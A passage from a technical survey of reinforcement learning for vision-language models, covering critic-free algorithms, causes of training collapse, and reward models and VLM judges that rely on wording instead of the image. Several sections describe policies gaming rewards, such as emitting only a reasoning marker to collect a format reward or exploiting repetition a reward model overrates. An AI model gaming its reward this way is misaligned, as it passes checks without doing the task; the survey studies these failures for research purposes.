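| Qwen3.5 in the HopChain experiments (March 2026) | Checks only | SAPO |
| InternVideo3 (June 2026) | Checks only in its rule-based stage | GSPO |

GSPO and SAPO are related to GRPO and also work without a critic. GSPO applies clipping to whole responses instead of single tokens. SAPO replaces the hard clipping limit with a weight that shrinks smoothly as a token's probability moves away from its old value. *Soft Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that SAPO outperformed both GSPO and a version of GRPO on an early Qwen3-VL model with the same amount of computation.

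The *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) gives the clearest account of a two-stage design. The model first trains for 600 iterations on problems with known answers. Rules score the object-location tasks, and GPT-OSS-120B, a large open language model from OpenAI, checks most other answers. GPT-OSS-120B is also supposed to reject correct answers that rest on flawed reasoning. The developers found it more robust than text matching, but it reasons in writing, and model judges that do so were easier to fool in the text-only study. Its size may help, since larger general models were usually harder to fool in that study.

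The next 300 iterations use open-ended prompts. A reward model compares each response with one from a stronger model, reasons about the difference and gives a score. Penalties apply to overconfident claims and answers in the wrong language, and an invented reference or link reduces the reward to zero. The developers added these penalties partly to limit reward hacking.

ByteDance's Seed1.5-VL mixes prompts with checked answers and prompts with a learned reward throughout training, and uses one critic for both. The KL coefficient is zero on prompts with checked answers, to let the policy explore, and 0.00001 on prompts with a learned reward, to discourage reward hacking. The GLM-V Team dropped the KL term after finding that it held their models back. InternVideo3 keeps one even in a stage where rules supply all the rewards.

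## Whether the optimiser or the reward model makes training collapse

Whether a developer needs a critic or a KL term depends partly on what makes training collapse. The cause may be the update, the step that turns rewards into changes in the policy's weights. The critic may be inaccurate, a few advantages may be far larger than the rest, or a token's probability ratio may grow very large. The reward model may instead be at fault. If it gives a high score to a response unlike anything in its training data, even an optimiser that works correctly will make such responses more common.

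A better reward model won't help much if the optimiser's updates are causing the collapse, while a more careful optimiser will mostly delay a collapse caused by the reward model's signal.

### From one bad update to collapse

Suppose PPO's critic predicts that a half-finished caption will earn 2.0, when such captions earn 0.5 on average. A good caption that earns 0.8 should have an advantage of 0.3. With $\gamma = \lambda = 1$, its remaining tokens instead get 0.8 − 2.0 = −1.2, and PPO makes them less likely. This error cancels out over many responses, because the critic predicts before the policy picks the next token, so the error is the same whichever token follows. A small batch may contain too few responses for the error to cancel. If $\lambda$ is below 1, the critic's predictions replace part of the actual reward, and some of the error remains however large the batch is. *Learning Without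 Critics?* (2025), a study of GRPO on classic reinforcement learning tasks, describes the critic as a known source of instability and bias.

Extreme advantages can arise without a critic. *R1-Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a batch with 255 rewards of 1 and a single reward of 0. The mean is 0.996 and the standard deviation only 0.062, so after normalisation the wrong response has an advantage of about −16 and each correct one has 0.06, which gives the wrong response as much weight as the other 255 together. How extreme an advantage can get depends on how many responses the algorithm normalises at once. An outlier among $n$ responses can be at most $\sqrt{n-1}$ standard deviations from the mean, so in a GRPO group of 8 no advantage can exceed 2.65 in magnitude.

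Clipping should keep a single token from dominating an update, but it sometimes fails to. Zhang, Lu and colleagues illustrate this with four tokens, shown here as probabilities with $\epsilon = 0.2$.

| Probability when sampled | Probability now | Ratio | Advantage | Loss after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000045 | 0.905 | 19,930 | −1 | 19,930 |
| 0.82 | 0.905 | 1.1 | −1 | 1.1 |
| 0.82 | 0.905 | 1.1 | +0.5 | −0.55 |
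| 0.0067 | 0.905 | 134 | −0.5 | 67 |

The advantage is −1, so clipping does not limit the correction on the top token. With an advantage of +1, it would have limited the loss to −1.2. The correction is about 18,000 times as strong as the one on the token below it. Because all tokens share the same weights, a step that large can scramble the probabilities of ordinary words. The next batch then contains worse text and more extreme ratios, and this repeats until the policy produces gibberish or the loss overflows.

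Many developers also cap the total size of an update, which limits the damage, but the update still consists almost entirely of one token's correction. Ratios are most likely to drift when a developer makes several updates on each batch or drops the KL penalty. Zhang, Lu and colleagues note that many recent methods do both.

### From one bad reward to collapse

Now suppose the update is sound but the reward is wrong. The policy writes four descriptions of a parked motorcycle. Three are ordinary and score 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. The fourth repeats "the motorcycle is red" until it reaches the length limit, and the reward model, which was not trained on repetitive responses, gives it 3.0. Its RLOO advantage is 2.5, while the ordinary descriptions get −0.97, −0.83 and −0.70. The update therefore makes the repetition more likely and all three ordinary descriptions less likely.

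Clipping only slows this down. If a token starts with a probability of 0.01 and each batch raises it by the 20% that clipping allows, it passes 0.5 after 22 batches. The KL penalty does set a limit, but the limit depends heavily on $\beta$. The repetition keeps its lead until it is about 500 times as likely as under the reference model with $\beta = 0.4$, and about 70 billion times as likely with $\beta = 0.1$.

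*Stop Summation* (2025) traces a collapse of this kind almost step by step in a text-only model, Qwen2.5-7B. The reward combined a check of the final answer with scores from a process reward model. For 360 steps, the incorrect responses were longer and more repetitive than the correct ones, and training continued normally. At step 361, some long and highly repetitive responses were marked correct, and by step 365 training had collapsed.

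Optimiser failures and reward-model failures can both end in long, garbled or repetitive text, so the cause can't be identified from the final outputs alone. Experiments that change only the reward or only the optimiser are more useful for finding it.

### The same algorithms with different reward models

In *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs*, Amirloo, Fauconnier and colleagues (2024) at Apple trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.6 with both PPO and RLOO, using reward models they had fitted to public preference datasets.

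The POVID dataset has 17,000 pairs. The preferred response in each is an answer from LLaVA's instruction data, and the rejected one is the same answer after GPT-4V has inserted mistakes. VLFeedback has 80,000 examples, in which GPT-4V ranked responses from 12 VLMs. The researchers tested each reward model on held-out pairs from both datasets and from RLHF-V, the set of human corrections.

| Reward model's training data | Accuracy on POVID | Accuracy on RLHF-V | Accuracy on VLFeedback |
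|---|---|---|---|
| POVID | 0.99 | 0.34 | 0.59 |
| POVID and RLHF-V | 0.97 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| VLFeedback | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.82 |

The POVID reward model was almost perfect on its own kind of data and worse than guessing on RLHF-V. A reward model that had only learned to recognise edits would fail this way, because the edited response is the worse one in POVID and the better one in RLHF-V.

Both PPO and RLOO collapsed with the POVID reward model, but both were stable with the VLFeedback reward model on the same POVID prompts and images.

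RLOO has no critic, so an inaccurate critic can't explain its collapse. Amirloo and colleagues also normalised its rewards with a mean and standard deviation computed before training, which rules out the sudden jump to −16 in the example above. PPO and RLOO shared a policy, prompts and a KL penalty as well as a reward model, but changing the reward model was enough to make both work.

This is good evidence that the reward signal caused these collapses, but it does not show which property of the reward model mattered. VLFeedback is larger and more varied than POVID, and its pairs come from ranking responses instead of editing them. The reward model evidently did not need high accuracy on every dataset, since the one trained on VLFeedback scored only 0.53 on RLHF-V and training was still stable. It may have helped that about 35% of VLFeedback's responses came from the LLaVA-1.5 series, whose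 models are closely related to the policy and write in a similar style.

Even when training was stable, PPO and RLOO were not reliably better than DPO. The next table includes POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if an object is in the image, and a version of MMHal-Bench in which the grader, GPT-4o, is also given the image. MM-Vet tests knowledge and visual reasoning.

| Training of LLaVA-1.6 | POPE | MMHal-Bench, with image | LLaVA-Bench | MM-Vet | Labelled objects mentioned |
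|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4 | 2.75 | 80.9 | 43.9 | 68.1% |
| DPO on POVID | 88.1 | 3.07 | 78.1 | 40.6 | 73.5% |
| PPO, VLFeedback reward model | 87.5 | 3.09 | 80.2 | 40.5 | 67.2% |
| RLOO, VLFeedback reward model | 87.2 | 2.72 | 78.7 | 42.3 | 64.6% |

PPO beat DPO by two points on LLaVA-Bench and mentioned fewer of the objects in each picture, but the two used different preference data. When Amirloo and colleagues ran DPO directly on VLFeedback, it scored about 91 on LLaVA-Bench, far above PPO, but only 81.8 on POPE. The prompts also seem to have mattered, since the PPO and RLOO results followed much the same pattern as DPO on POVID, even though their rewards came from a model that had not been trained on POVID's responses.

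According to a footnote, runs with a higher reward did no better on the benchmarks than runs with a lower reward and a smaller KL divergence. Larger values of $\beta$ gave better results, and neither algorithm was clearly better. So even a run that avoids collapse can reach a point where more reward no longer means a better policy.

### Collapse when the reward is a fixed rule

A bad reward model can't be the only cause of collapse, because training also collapses when the reward comes from a rule. The clearest case for VLMs is R1-Reward, a reward model that reasons in writing before choosing between two responses. When Zhang, Lu and colleagues trained it, R1-Reward was the policy, and it earned a reward if its verdict, "1" or "2", matched the preference label.

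The researchers first tried Reinforce++, an algorithm that has no critic and normalises advantages over the whole batch. The run collapsed around step 150. The loss became "not a number", and the policy produced garbled text up to the maximum length.

They attribute the collapse to exploding ratios and extreme advantages. With only two possible verdicts, the policy soon gets most of each batch right, and a rare mistake then receives an extreme advantage. The four-token example illustrates the ratio problem but was not measured in the failed run.

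Their replacement, StableReinforce, changes the algorithm in two places and adds a new reward.

Pre-clipping limits the ratio to between 0.001 and 1,000 before the usual clipping. This reduces the loss on the top token in the example from 19,930 to 1,000. Because the limit is a hard cut-off, the token also no longer affects the update. Pre-clipping changes only the most extreme ratios, so the ratio of 134 in the last row stays the same.

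The advantage filter sets any advantage more than three standard deviations from the mean to zero. With rewards of 0 and 1, this discards every wrong verdict once the policy gets more than 90% of a batch right. This keeps training stable, but the policy learns nothing directly from its few remaining mistakes.

The new reward deals with a mismatch between reasoning and verdict. The policy sometimes argued that response 2 was better and then answered "1". If the label happened to be 1, the rule rewarded the whole response, including the reasoning that contradicted it. Zhang, Lu and colleagues had another VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, check whether the reasoning supported the verdict, and combined the rewards as

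$$R = R_{\text{result}}\,(1 + 0.5\,R_{\text{consistency}}) + 0.5\,R_{\text{format}}$$

A correct verdict in the right format earns 2.0 if the reasoning matches it and 1.5 if the reasoning contradicts it. A wrong verdict earns at most 0.5, even if the reasoning matches it. If the consistency reward did not depend on a correct verdict, the policy could earn it by giving consistent reasoning for a wrong answer.

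They also fine-tuned the policy on GPT-4o's reasoning for 200,000 preference pairs before reinforcement learning. For reinforcement learning, they kept only pairs that GPT-4o did not judge correctly on its first attempt. Harder pairs should also make extreme advantages rarer, since the policy is less likely to get nearly every pair in a batch right.

| Training of R1-Reward | Accuracy on VL-RewardBench |
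|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 64.8% |
| Reinforce++ | Collapsed |
| StableReinforce without pre-clipping | 67.4% |
| StableReinforce without the advantage filter | 69.0% |
| StableReinforce | 71.9% |

Removing either algorithmic change made training less stable and lowered accuracy but did not cause a complete collapse, so the two faults may have made each other worse in the original run. When the researchers removed the consistency reward, the models hallucinated so much that it was hard to get stable evaluation results, whichever algorithm they used. This is a fault in the reward signal, even though a rule supplied the main reward.

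*CPGD* (2025) better isolates the effect of the update by comparing ten algorithms on one VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, without the usual KL penalty. REINFORCE++, RLOO and GRPO all developed unstable ratios and collapsed partway through training. GRPO stayed stable with dual clipping, which also limits the loss when the advantage is negative. If that limit were 3, the top token in the example would have a loss of 3 instead of 19,930. GRPO also stayed stable with a penalty on policy drift, which kept the ratio within a reasonable range.

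The reward was the same in the stable and unstable runs, so the difference came from how the algorithm handled the ratio. Four other algorithms left the ratio out of the loss and did not collapse in this way either. However, a stable update does not protect against a reward that the policy can earn without answering. With two of the four, responses shrank to almost nothing, such as the marker that opens the reasoning, because this was enough to earn the format reward.

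### The settings that made PPO work

None of these experiments with fixed rules included PPO with a critic. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) studied it on text-only models in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, partly to find out why PPO did poorly in academic comparisons even though commercial developers had used it successfully.

The researchers started with a basic version of PPO and a batch size of 64, then added one change at a time. Some of their tasks were programming problems from the APPS benchmark, where a program earned a reward of 10 if it passed every test case and 0 otherwise. They measured success on APPS as the share of problems solved within five attempts. For dialogue, they used scores from a reward model that took no part in training.

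| Training (34B for code, 7B for dialogue) | APPS, introductory | APPS, competition | Dialogue score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 38.6% | 3.9% | 0.532 |
| Basic PPO | 18.0% | 1.1% | 0.706 |
| With advantage normalisation | 38.1% | 4.6% | 0.716 |
| With a larger batch as well | 42.3% | 7.5% | 0.716 |
| With a moving reference model as well | 44.4% | 9.1% | 0.718 |

Basic PPO cut the model's success rate on introductory problems by more than half, although the reward signal was almost perfect. This is strong evidence that poor settings alone can ruin a training run. On dialogue, where a learned reward model provided the reward, changing the same settings made almost no difference.

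Advantage normalisation repaired most of the damage here, yet Zhang, Lu and colleagues attribute instability to it. The scale of the rewards probably explains the difference. Rewards of 0 and 10 can produce large raw advantages, which normalisation shrinks. But when nearly every response in a batch earns the same reward, normalisation magnifies the few differences that remain.

A larger batch averages out more of the noise, including the critic's errors. The moving reference model slowly follows the policy. Xu and colleagues reason that a frozen reference can hold the policy too close to its starting point on hard tasks. Model size also mattered. At 7 billion parameters, about the size of most VLMs in these experiments, even the improved PPO solved slightly fewer introductory problems than the supervised model, 29.4% against 30.0%.

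Amirloo and colleagues used a batch of 32 for PPO, so PPO's unimpressive results may be partly due to its settings. Batch size is less likely to explain why training collapsed with the POVID reward model, because RLOO, which used a batch of 256, collapsed too.

### DPO can collapse as well

Xu and colleagues also prove that if a reward model fits the preference pairs as well as possible, the policy that maximises PPO's objective under it also has the lowest possible DPO loss. This holds because every policy corresponds to an implicit reward, so the lowest loss a reward model can reach equals the lowest possible DPO loss. If PPO can exploit a flaw in such a reward model, DPO can therefore arrive at the same bad policy.

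Some policies that minimise the DPO loss are ones PPO could not produce. For example, such a policy can give a probability of 0.9 to a response that nobody compared and that the reference model never produces. Under PPO, the KL penalty on that response would be infinite. DPO's derivation assumes that the reference model gives every response some probability, but in a small synthetic test with eight prompts and eight responses, DPO also raised the probability of an unlabelled response from 0.11 to 0.23.

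The theorem concerns the best possible policies, so it does not show that PPO will find one. The experiments are more persuasive. Xu and colleagues trained Llama 2 on SafeRLHF, a text dataset labelled for safety and helpfulness.

| Training of Llama 2 | Safe responses |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on general instructions | 41.6% |
| DPO | 55.4% |
| DPO after fine-tuning on safe responses | 71.8% |
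| The same, without pairs whose responses share a safety label | 95.8% |
| Four rounds of iterative DPO | 99.9% |
| PPO | 99.5% |

DPO improved as its starting model and data came closer together. Iterative DPO was as safe as PPO but clearly less helpful. On CodeContest, a harder set of programming problems, the supervised model solved 15.2% and PPO solved 22.4%. DPO solved none after one pass through the data and often wrote meaningless code, so training can collapse without PPO or a reward model.

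### PPO and DPO on the same safety data

SPA-VL offers the closest equivalent for images. Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 with PPO and with DPO on different amounts of their safety data. MM-SafetyBench measures how often harmful requests with images succeed, and HarmEval measures the share of unsafe responses. HelpEval measures how often GPT-4V rates the policy's response above its own when both are safe.

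| Training pairs | Attacks that succeed, PPO / DPO | Unsafe responses, PPO / DPO | HelpEval wins, PPO / DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 18.8% / 18.8% | 41.9% / 26.0% | 28.6% / 35.7% |
| 5,000 | 10.3% / 4.5% | 10.2% / 1.9% | 48.5% / 42.9% |
| 10,000 | 4.3% / 2.5% | 0% / 0.4% | 67.6% / 40.9% |
| 30,000 | 0.7% / 0.6% | 0% / 0% | 52.1% / 45.7% |
| 90,000 | 0.5% / 1.5% | 0% / 0.8% | 71.0% / 50.6% |

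Before training, 20.5% of the attacks succeeded and 44.2% of the HarmEval responses were unsafe. DPO needed less data than PPO to become safe, but PPO caught up by 30,000 pairs. PPO was more helpful from 5,000 pairs onwards. Its lead on HelpEval was 27 points with 10,000 pairs, 6 with 30,000 and 20 with 90,000, so the size of the lead is uncertain. On Anthropic-Helpful, a text-only test, both scored 70 with the full dataset.

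PPO also did less damage to general ability than DPO. With 90,000 pairs, the POPE score fell from 85.9 to 82.1 under PPO and to 80.3 under DPO. On GQA, which asks about objects and their relationships, accuracy fell from 62.0% to 60.7% under PPO and to 58.6% under DPO.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues chose their settings to test the dataset, not to get the best from either method. PPO's learning rate was half of DPO's, which may partly explain its slow start. They used a batch size of only 8, far smaller than the one that had harmed PPO on programming problems, yet obtained useful policies at the larger data sizes. Refusing a harmful request is probably easier to learn than writing a correct program. Their preference pairs also included responses from LLaVA-1.5, so the reward model was trained on text much like the policy's own.

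### Newer algorithms and falling entropy

Recent experiments on VLMs mostly compare critic-free algorithms with each other, so they offer little direct evidence on whether removing the critic makes training more stable. *Self-Rewarded Multimodal Coherent Reasoning Across Diverse Visual Domains* (2025) describes PPO's updates as less noisy and GRPO as more sensitive to errors in the reward. This is plausible because GRPO magnifies small reward differences within a group, but the paper presents it as background, not as an experimental result.

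Developers increasingly watch the policy's entropy, which measures how widely it spreads probability over possible next tokens. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, describes a typical collapse in which entropy drops from 0.4 to below 0.05 and the policy gives the same response every time. The responses in a group then earn identical rewards, so every advantage is zero and learning stops. The guide suggests raising the upper clipping limit, so that unlikely tokens can gain probability faster, or adding a small entropy bonus.

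Language models can also collapse while entropy rises. *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics* (2026) reports that a sharp rise in entropy consistently accompanied collapse across models and datasets. Remedies for the gap between the current policy and the one that generated the batch did not always help, and their success was closely tied to how well they controlled entropy growth. An exploding ratio between the two policies' probabilities may therefore sometimes be a symptom of a policy that is already becoming random.

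*Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) reports that a 7-billion-parameter VLM also collapsed late in training under DAPO, a variant of GRPO that drops the KL penalty. Adding entropy regularisation and a method that encourages the model to use the image prevented the collapse. DAPO also samples its prompts differently from GRPO, so the missing penalty may not be the whole explanation.

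*Long-MDR* (2026) trains research agents that work with images. If entropy keeps falling after the reward has stopped rising, the developers return to the last checkpoint before the collapse and continue with a lower learning rate and a stronger entropy bonus. They don't apply the stronger bonus from the start, because early training already involves plenty of exploration.

### What is specific to images

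Exploding ratios and badly scaled advantages can occur in any language model, but vision-language models have another source of instability, the vision encoder. *One RL to See Them All* (2025) reports sudden spikes in gradient size during reinforcement learning on a mixture of visual tasks. The developers compared runs that trained only the language model, only the vision encoder, or the whole model. Gradients were much larger when the encoder was trained. They stayed about the same size from layer to layer in the language model but grew as they passed back through the encoder.

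Training the encoder alone hardly improved the policy, so the developers froze both the encoder and the projector. They also found that the policy's answers sometimes contained the special tokens that stand for an image, a fault that had not shown up in overall scores.

*Semi-off-Policy Reinforcement Learning for Vision-Language Slow-Thinking Reasoning* (2025) found that freezing the encoder improved average results for two 38-billion-parameter InternVL models. The suggested reason is that training on long chains of reasoning disturbs the match between images and words. The earlier geometry runs, which used a trainable encoder, lost accuracy at finding points on charts. This fits the explanation, but those runs had no frozen-encoder run for comparison.

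A collapse can also affect images and text unequally. The *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026), on a model that handles text, images and audio, describes sudden rises or falls in entropy early in reinforcement learning. The model gradually became worse at combining different types of input and began to favour some over others. One attempted fix discarded responses whose probabilities differed too much between the generation software and the training software. Many of the discarded responses had low entropy, and without them entropy collapsed quickly.

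However, freezing every visual part isn't always best. Zhang, Chen and colleagues kept the encoder frozen and compared PPO with and without training the projector. On text-only attacks, the two versions were about equally safe. On HarmEval, which uses images, training the projector lowered the harm score from 19.3 to 10.9.

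## Whether the reward model judges the image or only the text

Amirloo and colleagues' POVID reward model, which made both PPO and RLOO collapse, did worse than guessing on RLHF-V. It may have learned a text-only shortcut, predicting the preferred response from patterns in the wording without using the image.

### How the wording gives the label away

A reward model tends to learn the most easily detected difference between preferred and rejected responses first, and length is easy to detect. In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) found that the preferred response was the longer one in 31.5% of pairs in POVID, 59.8% in VLFeedback and 67.8% in RLHF-V. A rule that always picks the shorter response would therefore be right on about two thirds of POVID's pairs but only about a third of RLHF-V's.

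Response length explains only part of the problem. Reward models trained on text alone lost only a little accuracy when Li, Wen and colleagues balanced the test sets so that the preferred response was longer as often as it was shorter.

POVID's rejected responses can also be recognised by their style, because the mistakes that GPT-4V inserted often describe things the question did not ask about. For example, if the question is what colour a bus is, the good answer might be "The bus is red" and the altered one "The bus is blue, and a man with an umbrella is waiting beside it." A reward model can rank this pair correctly without using the image, by penalising unrequested description. The same rule would pick the wrong answer if the good one were "The bus is red, and there are shops behind it" and the altered one were "The bus is blue".

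Li, Wen and colleagues slightly reworded both responses in a POVID example. Neither the reward model nor a copy trained without images gave the correct response the higher score. One example can't show how common the shortcut is, so they also tested whole datasets.

### Reward models trained without images

Each reward model was built from InternVL2-8B, an open VLM with 8 billion parameters, and trained on one of the three datasets with its vision encoder frozen. The table gives each model's accuracy on new pairs from all three datasets.

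| Training data | VLFeedback pairs | POVID pairs | RLHF-V pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback (79,258 prompts) | 87.1% | 89.5% | 69.0% |
| POVID (16,336 prompts) | 60.0% | 100.0% | 47.8% |
| RLHF-V (5,265 prompts) | 67.5% | 75.0% | 87.0% |

Reward models averaged 91.4% accuracy on pairs from the dataset they were trained on and 68.1% on pairs from the other two. Training on VLFeedback gave better results on the other two datasets, but not because of VLFeedback's size. Training on only 3,000 of its prompts gave an average accuracy of 78.8% on those datasets, compared with 79.3% for the full set.

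They then removed the images from training, testing or both, and measured accuracy on familiar data.

| Images in training | Images in testing | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 87.1% | 100.0% | 87.0% | |
| No | No | 85.4% | 99.5% | 85.5% | 1.2 points |
| No | Yes | 86.2% | 99.8% | 84.0% | 1.4 points |
| Yes | No | 82.5% | 98.8% | 84.3% | 2.8 points |

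Removing the images from both stages lowered the score by only 1.2 points, so the text alone is nearly enough to predict these labels. The ordinary reward models may still have used the images to reach the same judgments. The last row is more direct evidence that they relied little on the images, because those reward models had images throughout training and lost only 2.8 points when the images were hidden at test time.

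A reward model can rely on some text features without harm. Whether a response is polite or its algebra is sound may not depend on the image, which helps explain why Zhang, Yang and colleagues could improve reward models with text-only preference data. Relying on a text pattern becomes a problem when the pattern holds only in one dataset. In this study, text-only reward models did well on familiar pairs and poorly on unfamiliar ones.

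### Shortcut-failure degradation

To measure how much a reward model relies on such patterns, Li, Wen and colleagues trained a text-only copy from the same starting weights on the same pairs. They then split each unfamiliar test set into pairs the copy ranked correctly and pairs it ranked wrongly. Shortcut-failure degradation is the ordinary reward model's accuracy on the first group minus its accuracy on the second.

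Suppose the text-only copy gets 240 of 400 pairs right. If the ordinary reward model gets 85% of those 240 right but only 45% of the other 160, its degradation is 40 points. Its overall accuracy would be 69%, which does not show this gap.

The actual values ranged from 14.2 to 57.5 points across the six combinations of training and test data, and averaged 39.5. Even with access to the images, the reward models did far worse on pairs that the text-only copy got wrong. Some of the difference may have another cause, because a pair with a wrong label or an unusually subtle mistake would be hard for both models. Shortcuts still seem the best explanation for most of it, given how little the image mattered on familiar data.

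InternVL2 can divide an image into sub-images before encoding them, which gives the reward model more detail. Allowing more sub-images generally improved accuracy on unfamiliar data, except for the VLFeedback reward model, but raising the limit from 6 to 12 barely reduced the degradation.

### Giving more weight to pairs the text can't settle

Li, Wen and colleagues argue that large datasets contain too many shortcuts to remove, including some that people can't recognise. They instead train the reward model alongside a text-only copy and use the copy to set how much each pair counts.

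Let $\mathcal{L}$ be the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss on one pair and $\mathcal{L}_t$ the text-only copy's loss on it. A large $\mathcal{L}_t$ means that the wording does not reveal the label. The weight is the copy's share of the combined loss:

$$w = \frac{\mathcal{L}_t}{\mathcal{L}+\mathcal{L}_t}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{aware}} = w\,\mathcal{L}$$

The algorithm treats $w$ as a fixed number at each step, so the reward model can't lower its loss by manipulating the weight.

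Information theory gives a reason for this form. The average loss of a well-trained model approximates its remaining uncertainty about the label. If the image removes a fraction $\rho$ of the uncertainty left after reading the text, then $\mathcal{L} = (1-\rho)\mathcal{L}_t$, and the weight becomes

$$w = \frac{\mathcal{L}_t}{(1-\rho)\mathcal{L}_t+\mathcal{L}_t} = \frac{1}{2-\rho}$$

The weight is 0.5 when the image adds nothing and 1 when it settles which response is better. The weight can fall below 0.5 for individual pairs, because the text-only copy may do better on them than the main reward model.

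The next table shows two pairs. The main reward model scores the preferred response one point higher in both, but the text-only copy ranks only the easy pair correctly.

| | Easy pair | Hard pair |
|---|---|---|
| Text-only copy's lead for the preferred response | 3 | −1 |
| Text-only loss $\mathcal{L}_t$ | 0.05 | 1.31 |
| Main loss $\mathcal{L}$ | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Weight $w$ | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Weighted loss | 0.04 | 0.25 |

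This method gives the hard pair six times the weight of the other, whereas ordinary training would weight them equally. The weighted loss cannot exceed $\mathcal{L}_t$, so a pair with obvious wording has little influence even if the main reward model gets it wrong.

Average accuracy on unfamiliar data rose from 68.1% to 78.5%, and shortcut-failure degradation fell in all six combinations. Accuracy on familiar data fell from 91.4% to 90.2%, as one would expect if some of the original accuracy came from shortcuts. Smaller reward models also improved, by 6.4 points at 2 billion parameters and 6.8 points at 4 billion. The method needs a second network during training, which developers can discard afterwards.

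### Choosing the best of 64 responses

Li, Wen and colleagues also used the reward models for best-of-N selection. InternVL2-8B generated 64 responses to each prompt, each reward model chose one, and GPT-4o graded the chosen responses. MMHal-V is MMHal-Bench with the image included in the grading.

| Reward model | MM-Vet | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.4 | 73.3 | 3.26 |
| VLFeedback, ordinary | 49.0 | 80.5 | 3.70 |
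| VLFeedback, shortcut-aware | 50.2 | 84.7 | 3.74 |
| POVID, ordinary | 46.7 | 69.6 | 3.43 |
| POVID, shortcut-aware | 47.3 | 73.8 | 3.71 |
| RLHF-V, ordinary | 39.9 | 73.1 | 3.55 |
| RLHF-V, shortcut-aware | 44.5 | 79.6 | 3.61 |

The shortcut-aware version did better than the ordinary reward model in all nine comparisons. Selecting with some of the ordinary reward models lowered scores. The POVID reward model lowered the LLaVA-Bench score by almost four points, and the RLHF-V reward model lowered the MM-Vet score by a similar amount.

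These results are only partial evidence about reinforcement learning. Best-of-64 selection can make a response at most 64 times as likely, because the policy must produce it in one of 64 attempts. PPO can increase a response's probability far more, as the earlier example of a repetitive caption showed. A reward model could rank ordinary responses well and still overrate a strange one that only PPO training would find. A failure under best-of-64 selection is more informative, because PPO can probably also find a flaw that 64 samples expose.

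Research on image generators suggests that the tests used to select a reward model can miss important differences. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) compared two reward models that had the same accuracy, about 66%, on familiar preference pairs. One had also trained on pairs built by altering real photographs, and it scored 85.3% on tests of visual understanding, against 78.4% for the other. The difference was far more obvious in reinforcement learning, where the reward model trained on the extra pairs brought steady improvement. Both reward models scored generated pictures rather than written responses, so this is only indirect evidence about vision-language models.

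### Judges with a blank or swapped image

Many developers now replace the scalar reward model with a VLM judge, which is a VLM prompted or fine-tuned to grade responses. In *MM-JudgeBias*, Lee, Park and Im (2026) tested 26 of these judges. Each judge scored a response from 1 to 10, then scored it again after the researchers replaced the image with a black or unrelated one, or replaced the question with an unrelated one. The table shows how far the score fell as a share of the largest possible fall, so a drop from 9 to 5 counts as 0.5.

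| Judge | Black image | Unrelated image | Unrelated question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with reasoning | 0.68 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| LLaVA-Critic-7B | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.96 |
| LLaVA-Critic-72B | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.99 |
| Average of all judges | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.98 |

Nearly every judge detected when the response did not fit the question, but many still gave a high score when it did not fit the image. Neither larger size nor special training reliably fixed this. The larger version of LLaVA-Critic, a VLM fine-tuned for judging, did worse than the smaller one on both image tests. When three judges were retested with the option of refusing to score, the overall results barely changed.

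A black image is an imperfect test because a judge may react to an obviously missing image without checking the details of a real one. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, found that four commercial judges changed their verdict 77% of the time when the image was blank but only 57% of the time when it was the wrong one. Four open models showed the reverse pattern, changing their verdict 24% of the time with a blank image and 41% with the wrong one.

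How much the image contributes also depends on the test. Khanbayov and Kurban cite earlier work in which the image raised judges' accuracy on VL-RewardBench by less than 5%. *Grounding the Score* (2026) tests a process reward model on steps of visual reasoning. Removing the image from the judge's input lowered the overall score from 67.5 to 54.9, and also removing its written list of visual facts lowered the score to 48.2. These losses are much larger than the 2.8 points in the InternVL2 study, probably because it is harder to tell from the wording alone whether a reasoning step is correct.

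### Editing the picture to make a false claim true

Khanbayov and Kurban designed a more precise test. For example, if a response gives a bar's value as 60 when the chart shows 40, they edit the bar to show 60 and leave the response unchanged. A judge that checks the chart should then change its verdict. Their grounding score is the share of verdicts that change after such an edit, minus the share that change after a harmless alteration of the image.

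A low score could mean that the judge ignores the image or that it failed to detect the edit. The study therefore adds a detection test on the original image, in which the judge must score a correct response above one with a mistake about the image. If the two responses are equally plausible as text, a judge that can't see the image should succeed no more than half the time.

| Judge | Grounding score | Detection rate |
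|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| VisualPRM-8B, a process reward model | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| GPT-4o | 0.43 | 0.65 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision | −0.01 | 0.48 |

The figures are averages over four datasets, two of which have only 16 and 22 examples. On one of these small datasets, Llama-3.2-Vision detected every mistake in the original images but had a grounding score of zero. An auditor who ran only the editing test would have wrongly concluded that the model ignored the images.

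Under the paper's assumptions, the detection rate is the share of original images that the judge reads correctly, and the gap between the two columns comes mostly from edits the judge misses. On the two larger datasets, the typical judge acted on only about 54% of the edits to details it could otherwise read.

Most of these judges use the image, but not reliably. Several detection rates are also less impressive than they look, because judges without the image reached as much as 0.64 on one dataset. In a later test, Qwen3-VL-8B had a detection rate of only 0.21 on charts, with tied scores counted as failures.

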